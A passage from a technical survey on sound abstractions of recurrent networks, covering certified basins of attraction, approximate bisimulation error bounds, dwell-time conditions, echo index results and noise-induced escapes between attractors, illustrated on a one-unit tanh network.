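Certificates can cover much larger networks when the networks' designers choose the dynamics. *Phase Kernel Lifts Capacity of Dense Associative Memory* (2026) gives conditions under which every stored pattern has a ball of attraction and no two balls overlap. *Oscillator-Based Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) proves that the basins in its oscillator network have a minimum size that does not shrink as the network grows, and tests the bound on networks of 400 linked cycles. These proofs depend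 on a known, regular design, which ordinary training does not produce.

Harting and colleagues train a vector field and a Lyapunov function together, adjusting the vector field so that the basin of attraction is exactly the set where the Lyapunov function is below 1. The basin is certified by construction, so no verifier is needed after training, but the guarantee covers only one attractor.

### Basins as symbols

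An abstraction can treat a certified region as a single symbol. While the input stays the same, a state that enters the region never leaves, so the symbol needs no transitions to other symbols. If the region contains no unsafe states, every trajectory that starts there is safe. The rate at which V falls also limits how long V takes to reach a given level. For example, if V falls by at least 10% per step, it drops below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps.

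In the one-unit network, requiring V to fall by 10% per step certifies only states from about 0.047 upwards for the upper attractor and from about −0.047 downwards for the lower one. An abstraction therefore needs a third symbol for the gap between these regions. A state at 0.000001 takes 16 steps to leave the gap, and states closer to 0 take longer, so there is no upper limit on the time spent there. In a larger network, the gap contains the saddles and may also contain an attractor that the analyst has missed.

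A change of input can invalidate the certificate. The upper region of the one-unit network is certified only for zero input, and a pulse of −3 flips the bit. *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network in which every component of the hidden state provably stays between −2 and 2 under any input, but this bound does not distinguish one memory from another. To represent a memory that inputs can rewrite, an abstraction also needs to specify which inputs can move the state from one certified region to another.

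## Proved error bounds between a network and a reduced model

A certified region of attraction guarantees where a trajectory ends up. To replace the network with a smaller model, an analyst also needs to know how far apart their trajectories can be at any time. If the network is contracting, a short calculation bounds this distance for all time.

### Approximate bisimulation

In computer science, one system simulates another if it can match the other's every move while producing identical outputs. Requiring identical outputs allows little reduction of a system with continuous states, so *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007) lets the outputs differ by up to a fixed amount δ.

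Their definition pairs each network state x with one or more model states y. A set of pairs is a δ-approximate simulation relation if every pair (x, y) in it meets two conditions:

1. The outputs at x and y differ by at most δ.
2. If the network can move from x to x′ under some input, the model can move from y to some y′ under the same input, and (x′, y′) is also in the set.

Each starting state of the network must also be paired with a starting state of the model. An approximate bisimulation adds the reverse condition, that the network can match every move of the model.

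By induction, the outputs then stay within δ of each other at every step. If the model's outputs always stay more than δ away from the unsafe set, the network's outputs never enter it. This safety argument only requires the model to match every behaviour of the network. The reverse condition, that the network matches every behaviour of the model, matters for claims that the network can reach a certain output, because a model with extra behaviours could reach outputs that the network cannot.

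If one model approximates the network within δ₁, and a second model approximates the first within δ₂, then the second approximates the network within δ₁ + δ₂. An analyst could therefore replace a smooth network with a piecewise-linear one and then shrink the piecewise-linear network.

To find an approximate simulation relation, one usually looks for a simulation function V(x, y). V must be at least as large as the distance between the outputs, and for every transition of the network, the model must have a transition that keeps V from increasing. The pairs with V ≤ δ then form a δ-approximate simulation relation. *Approximate bisimulation relations for constrained linear systems* (2007) constructs its relations this way. A simulation function resembles a Lyapunov function, but it compares the states of two systems instead of comparing one state with an attractor.

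### A bound for all time

Suppose that the network's update F contracts at a rate r below 1, so that one step shrinks the distance between any two states to at most r times its previous value. Suppose also that the model's update G differs from F by at most e at every state the model visits. If x is the network's state and y is the model's, then after one step under the same input they differ by

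F(x) − G(y) = [F(x) − F(y)] + [F(y) − G(y)].

The first bracket is at most r times the previous distance and the second is at most e. If the two systems start together, the distance is at most e after one step, e(1 + r) after two and e(1 + r + r²) after three. It therefore never exceeds

e/(1 − r).

If they start a distance d apart, this adds at most r^t × d after t steps, which fades away.

For the one-unit network with no input, take the linear model around 0.9575 and all states within 0.1 of that point. Both systems stay in this interval because each step brings them closer to 0.9575. The second derivative there is at most 0.911, so Taylor's theorem gives e = ½ × 0.911 × 0.1², or about 0.0046. The slope is at most r = 0.243, so the bound e/(1 − r) is 0.0046/0.757, or about 0.006. The true error never exceeds 0.0036. If states below 0.85 are unsafe, the model always stays at least 0.0075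 away from them. This distance is larger than the error bound, so the network is safe too.

Only one of the two systems has to contract. Adding and subtracting G(x) instead requires the model to contract and the one-step error bound to hold at the states the network visits. The linear model contracts at a rate of 0.166, so this version gives a slightly tighter bound of 0.0055.

Contraction also allows a model with finitely many states. *Compositional Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Time Systems* (2016) notes that an algorithm can build such a model to any chosen accuracy for systems with a related stability property. In the example, rounding the state to a grid with spacing 0.015 after every step causes a one-step error of at most 0.0075. The total error then stays below 0.01, and 14 grid cells cover the interval. *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via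 Approximate Bisimulation* (2010) describes how a controller designed on such a model can be proved to work on the original system. In a large network, however, such a grid would again have far too many cells.

### Why the argument fails at a saddle

Errors grow near an unstable fixed point. If each step can double the distance between two states and adds an error of at most e, the bound after t steps is (2^t − 1)e. Over DreamerV3's 16-step training horizon, the bound is 65,535e, so keeping it below 0.1 would require a one-step error below about 0.0000015. Errors also grow along a saddle's repelling directions, however strongly it attracts along the others.

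Even a tiny error can change which attractor the model reaches. For example, if the model of the one-unit network is tanh(2x) − 0.0001, its one-step error is 0.0001 everywhere. When both systems start at 0.00005, the network rises to +0.9575, but the model moves to 0, then −0.0001, and eventually about −0.9576. Within 20 steps they are about 1.9 apart, roughly 19,000 times the one-step error.

No useful error bound can cover every trajectory that passes close to the boundary between two attractors' basins unless the reduced model reproduces that boundary exactly. A sound abstraction can instead allow both outcomes whenever the state may be too close to the boundary to tell which attractor the network will reach.

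### What researchers have proved

Most proved bounds between neural networks concern feedforward networks, which process each input in a single pass. Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, merges units in the same layer if they have the same activation function and their biases and total incoming weights from each group in the previous layer are within δ of each other. For common activation functions, whose slope is at most 1, the error bound after k layers is

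b × ((2a)^k − 1)/(2a − 1),

where a is the number of units in the widest layer times the largest weight, and b is proportional to δ. For a recurrent network, k is the number of steps, so this bound can grow exponentially with time. If 2a is below 1, it never exceeds b/(1 − 2a), which has the same form as e/(1 − r). With 256 units, however, every weight would have to be smaller than 0.002.

Analysing both networks together gives a tighter bound. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks and Application to Assured Neural Network Compression*, join a large network and a small one into a single network that outputs their difference. The largest output this combined network can produce is the error bound, which they compute. They tested the method on 27 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, 24 of which satisfy the safety property being checked. The small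 networks were enough to prove 18 of these safe. For the other six, the error bound was too large, at 0.037 or more.

These proofs were much faster, but the time saved overall was modest. Checking all 27 original networks took about 2,240 seconds, and 80% of that was spent on the nine for which the small networks were inconclusive. Computing the error bound also takes time because the combined network contains the large one.

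Drummond, Turner and Duncan (2021), in *Reduced-Order Neural Network Synthesis with Robustness Guarantees*, choose the weights of a smaller network to minimize a bound on its worst-case error relative to the original network. Their examples are tiny and the bounds are loose, but they note that the method can be extended to recurrent networks.

Adding the error back at every step extends the bound beyond one pass through the network. Xiang and Shao do this in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems Using Guaranteed Neural Network Model Reduction* (2023) for a simulated car whose neural network controls its distance from the car in front. Using a smaller controller cut the computation from 12.4 seconds to 1.1. However, the algorithm as printed widens the smaller controller's output by only half of the error bound, so it may miss some of the original controller's possible outputs.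 Adding the full bound would fix this, but the result would still cover only three seconds of driving.

For linear systems, there are error bounds that hold for unlimited time. Samari, Nejati and Lavaei (2025), in *Model Order Reduction from Data with Certification*, build a reduced model and a simulation function from two recorded trajectories, without knowing the system's equations. They assume the data are noise-free. The simulation function falls at a guaranteed rate, except for a term that depends on the size of the reduced model's input, so larger inputs give a larger error bound.

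One of the paper's examples shows that a valid bound can be too large to use. A controller designed on a one-dimensional model has to keep three variables of a motor within intervals 0.4 to 0.5 wide. The published error bound is 0.73, but recalculating it from the paper's definition, which uses squared distances, gives about 2.7. Both values are larger than the interval widths, so no model trajectory could be far enough inside the intervals to prove that the motor's variables stay within them. All 30 simulated runs stayed inside, but this does not follow from the bound.

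### Recurrent equilibrium networks

A recurrent equilibrium network combines linear dynamics with a layer of activation functions whose outputs can depend on one another within the same time step. Its weight parametrization makes the network contracting for every setting of the trainable parameters. Training also produces a matrix P that certifies the contraction by defining a distance under which any two states get closer at every step.

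In *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation*, Shakib (2025) shrinks the state of such a network by projecting it onto a smaller space. The projection is perpendicular in the distance defined by P, so it cannot move two states further apart. Shakib uses this to prove that the reduced network contracts at the same guaranteed rate, whatever its size, and that the reduction preserves a limit on how strongly changes in the input can affect the output.

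Shakib measured the reduced network's output error in simulations but did not prove a bound on it. The original network was randomly generated and had 100 state variables, which Shakib reduced to between 1 and 50 while keeping all 100 activation units. Over ten random inputs of 1,000 steps each, the average output error was typically a few percent. In a plotted example with ten state variables, the errors were less than a tenth the size of the output. The algorithm minimizes only the error in the network's linear part, and Shakib leaves the link between that error and the output error to future work. The paper cites proved error bounds for a simpler class of continuous-time networks.

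The e/(1 − r) argument suggests a way to fill this gap. The certificate already supplies r. An analyst would still have to bound the one-step error, which is the part of the network's next state that the projection removes. That bound would have to be measured with P and hold for all permitted inputs and all states the reduced network can visit. The result would be a proved error bound for all time, though it might be much larger than the errors Shakib measured.

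| Study | System | Reduction | Error bound | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prabhakar | feedforward networks | depends on δ | proved, no experiments | one pass |
| Xiang and Shao, 2022 | feedforward networks | 6 layers of 50 units to 2 of 10 | proved | one pass |
| Drummond and colleagues | feedforward networks | 16 units to 9 in the larger example | proved | one pass |
| Xiang and Shao, 2023 | car with feedforward controller | 5 layers of 20 units to 2 of 5 | proved for the controller alone | 300 steps |
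| Samari and colleagues | linear systems | up to 25 state variables to 2 | proved | unlimited |
| Shakib | recurrent equilibrium network | 100 state variables to 1–50 | measured only | tests of 1,000 steps |

### Contraction and memory

Contraction makes these bounds easy to prove, but it also limits a network's memory. A contracting network has at most one fixed point for each constant input, because two fixed points would have to move closer together at every step, and fixed points do not move. More generally, its response to an input sequence eventually stops depending on its starting state. It therefore cannot work as a flip-flop, and a world model built this way would eventually lose the information about whether the agent had picked up a key, unless later observations kept supplying it.

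Slower contraction allows longer memory but weakens the error bound. The bound multiplies the one-step error e by 1/(1 − r), which is also roughly the network's longest possible memory in steps. A network with r = 0.999 can retain information for about 1,000 steps, but its error bound is 1,000 times e. The sentiment classifiers had an eigenvalue of about 0.999 and one-step linearization errors of around 10%, so a bound of this kind would be useless for them. On a perfect line attractor, r is at best 1, and the bound grows by e at every step.

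### One bound for each basin

A network with several memories can still contract around each one. The analyst can therefore prove a separate error bound in part of each basin and treat a switch between memories as a discrete event. The reduced model then consists of local models and rules for switching between them.

For the one-unit network, the local models are the linear ones around +0.9575 and −0.9575, each with an error bound of 0.006. Suppose that the state is within 0.1 of the upper fixed point and receives a one-step pulse u. States never exceed 1, so the sign of 2x + u gives three cases:

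- If u is above −1.71, the state stays positive and returns to the upper fixed point once the input is zero again.
- If u is below −2, the state becomes negative and then converges to the lower fixed point.
- If u is between −2 and −1.71, the outcome depends on the exact state, so the reduced model must allow both.

A pulse of −3 takes every state in the upper region to between −0.86 and −0.76. After one step with no input, the state is between −0.94 and −0.90, where the lower local model applies. If that model starts at −0.923, in the middle of the possible range, it is at most 0.015 from the true state. This initial error shrinks, and two steps later the total error bound is below 0.007. Each switch starts a new local bound, so the error does not build up from one switch to the next.

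This reduced model is sound and still stores the bit, but it has no local model for states between its regions. After a pulse of −1.7, the state may be as low as 0.015, and it needs seven steps without input to return to the upper region. If another pulse arrives during that time, the model's rules do not determine the outcome. The analyst must either prove that pulses are far enough apart or add rules for the states between regions.

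Larger networks need more rules. A three-bit flip-flop has eight memories and 56 possible switches between them, and each rule must hold for every state in a high-dimensional region. None of the studies in the table combines local bounds with switches for a trained recurrent network. Combining them looks like the most direct way to turn a fixed-point explanation into a sound abstraction for a network with a few well-separated memories and brief, widely spaced inputs. A world model, however, receives a new action at every step, so its state may rarely have time to settle.

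## Theory and experiments on networks driven by inputs

A flip-flop network receives a brief pulse and then has time to settle, so its fixed points at zero input describe most of its behavior. In a world model, each action defines its own update with its own fixed points, and the next action usually arrives before the state reaches one.

### How fixed points move, appear and vanish

Let h*(u) be a fixed point under the constant input u. If the input changes by a small amount du, the fixed point moves by about

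(I − J)⁻¹B du,

where B is the matrix of derivatives of the update with respect to the input. The fixed points therefore form continuous families indexed by the input, like the sine generator's fixed points, one for each frequency. The formula breaks down where J has an eigenvalue of 1. At such an input, an attractor can meet an unstable fixed point and vanish with it, in the saddle-node bifurcation that leaves a ghost behind.

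The one-unit network has three fixed points for inputs between about −0.533 and 0.533, and only one outside that range.

| Constant input u | Lower attractor | Unstable point | Upper attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.958 | 0 | 0.958 |
| 0.3 | −0.908 | −0.311 | 0.978 |
| 0.5 | −0.802 | −0.585 | 0.986 |
| 0.6 | none | none | 0.989 |

As expected from the table, an input of 0.6 erases a negative bit, but the state takes 12 steps to cross zero from −0.9575. After 11 steps it is at −0.146, and if the input then returns to 0, the state falls back to −0.9575. So an 11-step pulse leaves the stored bit unchanged, while a 12-step pulse flips it. With an input of 1, the state crosses zero in only three steps. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing the timing as well as the fixed points for every input.

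The gap between pulses also affects whether the bit flips. If the input is 0.6 for 11 steps and then drops to 0 for one step, one more step at 0.6 flips the bit, because the state has not had time to recover.

Networks seem to acquire several attractors per input when a task requires long memory. In *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning*, Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues (2021) took hidden states that a network had reached on its task, ran the network from each one under the same constant input, and counted the distinct final states. Most standard networks had one attractor before training. On tasks with long delays, the training error fell as the count rose. One task was a maze in which an agent sees a cue at the start and needs it at the end of a corridor. The count can include slowly moving states that are not separate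 attractors, because it depends on a finite run and a tolerance of 10⁻⁴.

### Excitable network attractors

One way to include inputs in the description is to draw a graph whose nodes are attractors and whose arrows are switches that an input can cause. Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2019), in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, define an excitable connection from one attractor to another by the size of the push needed to make the switch. This threshold is the distance from the first attractor to the nearest part of the second one's basin. In the one-unit network with no input, both thresholds are 0.9575, the distance from either attractor to 0.

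In a large network, the shortest escape route may lie along a direction in which no input pushes the state. The extraction method therefore searches only where the inputs drive the state.

1. Run the trained network on its task, search for fixed points at zero input by minimizing q, and keep the stable ones.
2. For each attractor, collect the jumps that input pulses cause when the state is nearby. Find the few directions that account for most of these jumps.
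3. Lay a grid of states around the attractor in those directions, and run each one forwards with no input.
4. Draw an arrow to every other attractor that some grid state reaches. Label it with the distance to the nearest such state, which estimates the threshold.

A second label, the effective excitability, is the share of escaping grid states that reach the arrow's target, divided by the threshold. A high value means the switch is easy to trigger.

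The main experiments used echo state networks with 500 units, trained on a two-bit flip-flop. In an echo state network, training adjusts only the output layer. Here the output also fed back into the network, which has the same effect as changing the recurrent weights. The attractors lay in a plane, but pulses pushed the state out of it and into a three-dimensional space around each attractor, so a plot of the plane alone would not have shown how the network switches between attractors.

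One network had a mean squared error of about 10⁻³ but made a visible mistake around step 13,200. Its graph contained two attractors that the task did not require. One of them produced the output (−0.84, −0.40) instead of the correct (−1, −1), and an easily triggered transition led to it from the correct attractor. The mistake happened when a pulse caused this transition, which could not be inferred from the average error.

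In another test, Ceni and colleagues compared two networks with equally low training errors of about 10⁻⁴. The first network's graph contained two unwanted arrows, and its performance broke down when the standard deviation of the added noise reached 0.08. The second, whose graph had no unwanted arrows, did not break down until 0.14. A comparison of only two networks is suggestive at best.

These graphs are better explanations than a list of fixed points, but they are not sound abstractions. The grid had 12 points along each edge of a cube 18 units wide, so neighbouring points were about 1.6 apart and the search could miss a narrow basin between them. The method also assumes single-step pulses that arrive when the state is near an attractor. Ceni and colleagues left longer inputs to future work, and a world model's actions are longer inputs.

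### The echo index

When the input keeps changing, the state has no fixed point to settle at, but it can still stop depending on where it started. In *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020) count the different trajectories the network can end up following. For a given input sequence, a stable response is a trajectory, extending indefinitely into the past and future, that attracts all nearby trajectories under the same inputs. The echo index is the number of stable responses, provided that together they attract almost every starting state and stay a minimum distance apart. A contracting network has an echo index of 1 for every input sequence. The one-unit network with zero input has an echo index of 2, with one stable response for each value of the bit.

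The most useful result for safety is a sufficient condition for a stable response. It applies to a closed, bounded and convex region of states that the network cannot leave under any allowed input. Suppose that, at every state in the region and for every allowed input, the Jacobian multiplies the length of any displacement by at most a fixed μ < 1. Then each input sequence has exactly one trajectory that stays in the region for all time, and every other trajectory that starts in the region converges to it.

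For the one-unit network and inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the states from 0.7 to 1 form such a region. In the worst case, an input of −0.5 at the state 0.7, the next state is 0.716, which is still inside the region, and the slope is 0.974. A positive bit in this region therefore survives every sequence of inputs in that range, however quickly they change. If the inputs stay between −0.3 and 0.3, the region from 0.9 to 1 works, with a slope of at most 0.37. The error bound e/(1 − r) for a reduced model is then about 1.6e, compared with 38e for the wider range, so certificates become much less useful as the inputs approach the bifurcation.

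Ceni and colleagues also prove that the echo index depends on the size of the inputs. If a network has n attracting fixed points under some constant input, and each attracts at a uniform rate, then the network has at least n stable responses to every input sequence close enough to that constant. Very large inputs generally leave only one stable response, because they push every unit into the flat part of its activation function.

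Their one-unit example, x(t+1) = tanh(1.01x(t) + wu(t)), receives random inputs u between −1 and 1. Ten starting states ended on two responses when w was 0.0006, just below the bifurcation at w ≈ 0.0007, but on a single response when w was 0.01. That response kept switching between the places where the two attractors had been. They also trained a 500-unit network to pass on one of two varying signals, depending on a context set by an earlier pulse. When they ran it from 100 starting states without context pulses, it settled on two responses. Both wandered continually, so a search for fixed points at one input value would have missed most of their structure.

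Between these extremes, the echo index can depend on how long each input lasts. *Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions* (Ashwin and Ceni, 2023) studies networks that switch between a finite set of inputs. Suppose each input's attractors are fixed points whose basins fill the state space apart from a set of zero volume, and each attractor lies inside a basin, not on a boundary, for every other input. At each switch, the current attractor then lies in the basin of one of the new input's attractors, which becomes the next in the sequence. If every input lasts long enough, the echo index is at least the number of distinct sequences of attractors obtained this way. The paper proves that a sufficient duration exists but gives no formula for it.

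Their two-unit example has two attractors under the first input and one under the second. About 30 consecutive steps of the second input are enough to erase the memory. In simulations, longer runs of this input always left only one response. Shorter runs often preserved both responses, but could also erase the memory if the first input did not last long enough between them.

Switching quickly between inputs can also create responses. Ashwin and Ceni construct two one-dimensional maps, each with a single fixed point that attracts every state. Alternating between the maps produces infinitely many stable responses, although an analyst with a provably complete list of attractors for each input would expect only one.

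### Following a moving fixed point

If the network forgets quickly, its state can follow a fixed point that moves with the input. Suppose each step shrinks the distance to the current input's fixed point to at most r times its previous value, and the fixed point moves by at most m per step. Once the effect of the starting state has faded, the state is at most

rm/(1 − r)

from the fixed point of the input it has just received, and at most m/(1 − r) from the next one. With a small r, the state sits almost on the previous fixed point and trails the current one by a whole step.

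*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (Hannagan, 2026) found this pattern in a Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that processes an image over a series of internal steps. The model had 4,096 units and classified each image in 50 steps. The image features stay the same, but the network's memory of its own activity and the part of the image it attends to change at every step. At each step, Hannagan froze everything except the current state, so that the update depended only on that state, and applied the update repeatedly until the state stopped changing.

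This worked for 3,055 of 3,072 combinations of image and step. The Jacobian's spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, had a median of 0.15 and never exceeded 0.95. The state was on average 5.9 from the previous step's fixed point and 41.4 from the current one. Each step typically shrank the distance to 0.11 of its previous value while the fixed point moved by 37. With these values, the formulas above predict similar distances of 4.6 and 42, respectively.

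The lag therefore follows largely from fast attraction. Training contributes little to this attraction, since an untrained network had a median spectral radius of 0.05. Hannagan restarted the frozen maps 3,456 times from random states and from other images' states, and every run returned to its map's original fixed point. This is good evidence that each map has only one attractor, but the eigenvalues establish uniqueness only within a neighbourhood of unknown size around the fixed point.

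*Attractor metadynamics in terms of target points in slow–fast systems*, by Wernecke, Sándor and Gros (2018), suggests a way to test whether moving fixed points explain a trajectory. In a three-unit network with slowly changing thresholds, they measured the distance from the network's state to the point it would reach if the thresholds stopped changing. In one regime, this distance shrank as the thresholds changed more slowly. In another, it stayed about the same, so the fixed points had little influence on the dynamics.

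### Certificates and dwell times

A sound abstraction for a driven network needs certified regions that hold for a whole set of actions, as in the example with inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. For actions that can push the state out of its region, the abstraction also needs timing rules, such as a dwell time, which is a minimum time between switches from one input to another.

The one-unit network keeps a negative bit indefinitely if the inputs never exceed 0.6 and each run of positive inputs lasts at most ten steps and is followed by at least three steps at or below 0. This holds even though the network has no negative attractor when the input is held at 0.6. A state that starts between −1 and −0.913 is no higher than −0.3 after ten steps at 0.6, and three steps at 0 bring it back below −0.918. The update increases with both the state and the input, so lower inputs cannot leave the state higher.

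The state stays between −1 and −0.3, but this interval alone is not a certified region, because two more steps at 0.6 would take the state from −0.3 to above 0. The abstraction must therefore also record how long the input has been positive. *Stability of Switched Affine Systems* (2022) proves that this difficulty is general. With suitable dwell times, all trajectories of a switched affine system eventually stay in a bounded region, but there is usually no closed and bounded set that the state stays inside under every permitted switch.

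In larger networks, switching between inputs can cause instability even when every input has a strongly attracting fixed point. For example, if one input has a Jacobian with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and another has a Jacobian with rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5), all the eigenvalues are 0.5, but alternating between the inputs makes some displacements grow about 4.5-fold every two steps. If each input lasts at least five steps, every displacement shrinks before the next switch. The Continuous Thought Machine changes its map at every step, and its Jacobians typically stretch some direction 3.2-fold, so a spectral radius of 0.15 is not enough to show that the state keeps following the fixed point.

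Girard, Pola and Tabuada (2008), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems*, give a sufficient dwell time for continuous-time systems. Each input has its own Lyapunov function for the difference between two trajectories, which falls at a rate of at least κ. If switching inputs can increase the measured difference by at most a factor μ, any dwell time above

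ln(μ)/κ

guarantees that trajectories converge. If the difference halves in each unit of time and μ is 100, the dwell time must exceed 6.6. No dwell time is necessary if one Lyapunov function works for every input. In either case, Girard and colleagues show how to build a model that is approximately bisimilar to the system, to any chosen precision, and has finitely many states if the state space is bounded. The theorem assumes that the system forgets its starting state, so a network with memories would need a separate version for each one.

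Other results give conditions under which the state stays close to the fixed points. *Dwell time for local stability of switched systems* (Makarenkov and Phung, 2017) derives explicit dwell times, mainly for systems with two variables, and uses them to show when a switching current cannot make a simple model neuron fire. *Dwell time for switched systems with multiple equilibria on a finite time-interval* (2017) gives similar conditions for trajectories to stay within a chosen distance of an idealized attractor. These guarantees would suit an agent that holds each action for several steps, but if the agent can change its action at every step, the guarantee has to cover all the actions at once.

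### How many actions are feasible

For k discrete actions with n attractors each, an analyst must certify kn regions and make at most k(k − 1)n checks of where the state goes after a switch of action. An Atari joystick has 18 actions, so eight attractors per action would give 144 regions and at most 2,448 checks. These numbers are manageable, but certifying each region in a state space with hundreds of dimensions is harder.

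Dividing the state space into a grid is infeasible at that size, but *Symbolic Models for Stochastic Switched Systems* (2014) shows how to build an abstraction without one. In a contracting network, for example, recent actions can replace the grid cells because they almost completely determine the state. The table shows how many recent actions would locate the state to within 1% of the region's width, and how many action sequences the abstraction would then have to track.

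| Distance kept per step | Actions to remember | Sequences, 4 actions | Sequences, 18 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3 | 64 | 5,832 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 16,384 | 6 × 10⁸ |
| 0.9 | 44 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10⁵⁵ |

How quickly the network forgets matters more than the number of actions. With 18 actions, this approach looks feasible for a network that forgets within about three steps, but such a network is little use as a memory unless it also has several attractors.

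Continuous actions are feasible if one certificate covers their whole range. Otherwise the analyst has to divide the range into cells. With ten intervals per dimension, three action dimensions give 1,000 cells, which is probably manageable, but a simulated humanoid with 21 motors would need 10²¹. A fixed policy reduces the work because each region then needs certificates only for the actions the policy can choose there.

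In an RSSM, the random part of the state is also an input to the recurrent update, and it changes at every step even when the action stays the same. A certificate that covers only the actions therefore applies only to the noiseless version of the model.

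## Theory and simulation of noise-driven transitions

Without noise, a state inside a certified region of attraction never leaves it. If each update adds random noise of unbounded size, the state stays near an attractor only temporarily, because a long enough run will contain a series of disturbances that carries it into another basin. An analyst then needs to know how long the state stays and where it goes next.

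### The cheapest way out

Freidlin–Wentzell theory gives approximate answers when the noise is weak. Yan (2026), in *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory*, reviews it for continuous time. Kraut and Feudel, in *Enhancement of Noise-induced Escape through the Existence of a Chaotic Saddle*, use the discrete-time version, for systems of the form

x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + σξ(t),

where ξ(t) is a fresh standard Gaussian draw at each step. For the state to follow a chosen path, the noise must supply the difference between each new state and the one the update alone would have produced. A kick of size k has a probability density proportional to e^(−k²/2σ²), and the densities of independent kicks multiply. The density of a whole path is therefore proportional to e^(−S/σ²), where

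S = ½ Σ [x(t+1) − f(x(t))]²

is the cost of the path. As σ shrinks, the cheapest path out becomes exponentially more likely than the others. If the lowest possible cost is C, the mean exit time grows roughly as e^(C/σ²). More precisely, σ² times the logarithm of the mean exit time approaches C. Exits concentrate near the cheapest point on the basin boundary, which is typically a saddle, so saddles like those in the flip-flop network are likely exits under noise as well as under input pulses.

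In the one-unit network with no input, a path from 0.9575 to the boundary at 0 can take any number of steps.

| Steps | Cheapest route from 0.9575 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.458 |
| 2 | 0.24, 0 | 0.357 |
| 3 | 0.36, 0.13, 0 | 0.329 |
| 4 | 0.69, 0.29, 0.11, 0 | 0.319 |
| no limit | approaches 0 gradually | about 0.31 |

A kick's contribution to S grows with the square of its size, so several small kicks can give a lower total S than one large kick, even though the update pulls the state back between them. With σ = 0.1, the factor e^(−S/σ²) is about 25,000 times larger for the two-step route than for the single jump, and the mean exit time is on the order of e³¹, or 3 × 10¹³ steps. With σ = 0.3, the same formula gives only about 30 steps, and the weak-noise approximation is no longer reliable.

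### What the fixed points leave out

The linear model at 0.9575 has a slope of 0.166, which gives a minimum action of ½(1 − 0.166²) × 0.9575², or about 0.446, for reaching 0. With σ = 0.1, the estimated exit time is several hundred thousand times too long, because the model assumes that the pull towards the attractor keeps growing with distance, whereas in the network it weakens near the boundary and vanishes there.

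Kraut and Feudel found a similar problem in the Ikeda map, an idealized model of a laser pulse in an optical cavity. As they varied one parameter, the amount of noise needed to leave an attractor changed, even though the eigenvalues at its fixed point had size 0.9 wherever the fixed point existed. For some parameter values, the basin contained a chaotic saddle, a complicated set of unstable orbits that the state can move along without help from the noise, so less noise was needed to reach the boundary.

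Even a complete list of fixed points with their Jacobians does not determine the cost. Yan discusses the Maier–Stein model,

dx₁/dt = x₁ − x₁³ − (β + 1)x₁x₂²

dx₂/dt = −(1 + x₁²)x₂,

with Gaussian noise added to both equations. It has attractors at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and a saddle at the origin. Changing β moves none of these points, and differentiating the equations shows that it leaves all three Jacobians unchanged too. For β up to 3, the cheapest escape follows the straight line to the saddle, at a cost of ¼. Above 3, a curved path is cheaper. Two networks could therefore give identical results under fixed-point analysis and have exponentially different exit times.

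The most probable escape path is easier to find in a gradient system, where the state moves straight down a potential without noise. *Most probable escape paths in perturbed gradient systems* (2024) explains that in such systems this path is the noise-free path from the saddle to the attractor, run backwards. Trained recurrent networks generally have asymmetric weights and are not gradient systems, so an analyst would have to search for the path numerically.

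Local curvature does affect the factor in front of the exponential. Creaser, Tsaneva-Atanasova and Ashwin (2018), in *Sequential noise-induced escapes for oscillatory network dynamics*, use Kramers' formula, which for a one-dimensional potential V gives a mean escape time of about

2π/√(V″(a)|V″(b)|) × e^((V(b) − V(a))/ε),

where a is the minimum, b is the top of the barrier and ε measures the noise. The linearizations at a and b supply the two second derivatives, but the exponent depends on the whole barrier between them.

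### From attractors to a Markov chain

If the state spends nearly all its time near one attractor or another, an analyst can model the network as a Markov chain that jumps between attractors, where the probability of the next jump depends only on the current attractor. *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* (Brinkman, Yan et al., 2022) reviews an example with a population of neurons that switch randomly between active and inactive. Its average behaviour has two stable activity levels. The rate of escape from each level falls exponentially with a parameter that measures population size, and the two rates define a two-state chain. If the population leaves level A at rate r and level B at rate s, it spends a fraction s/(r + s) of its time near A in the long run.

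A system does not necessarily spend more time near the attractor where it recovers faster from small disturbances. Yan simulates an ecosystem with two attractors. Small disturbances die away almost twice as fast at the second as at the first, but the system spends 64% of its time near the first. With more than two attractors, the one that is hardest to leave may not be the most occupied either. In another of Yan's examples, the attractor with the highest escape barrier is occupied less than one that is easier to reach.

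The reduction requires jumps to be rare and settling between them to be fast, so that the effects of the state's history fade before the next jump. *Finite Markov chains coupled to general Markov processes* (2021) restates a theorem of this kind for weak noise, which says that the system cannot stay long in a basin without coming close to the minimum. In practice, a ghost could prevent fast settling, because it can hold the state for as long as an attractor would.

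Interactions between parts of a network can also make the reduction fail. Creaser and colleagues studied linked units that each have a quiet attractor and an oscillating one. With weak links, a chain that records which units have escaped predicted the timing of escapes well. Above a critical link strength, it failed because the links had changed the basin boundaries. For two strongly linked units, the first escape took much longer than it did without the link, and the second then followed much sooner.

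A network can also behave like a Markov chain without having an attractor for each state. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU networks of 50 to 200 units to imitate hidden Markov models with two to five states. With Gaussian noise as their only input, the networks reproduced the statistics of the models' outputs. Without noise, every run converged to a single fixed point, but with noise the network's state moved around a closed orbit, slowing in regions that corresponded to different outputs.

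In a network trained on two hidden states, Torre and colleagues traced the jumps to two groups of three "kick neurons", which stay near their activation threshold until accumulated noise pushes them over it. Silencing these neurons kept the network's state in its current region. Fixed-point analysis of the noise-free network would have found one attractor and missed the hidden states that the network was trained to imitate.

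### Repeated boundary crossings

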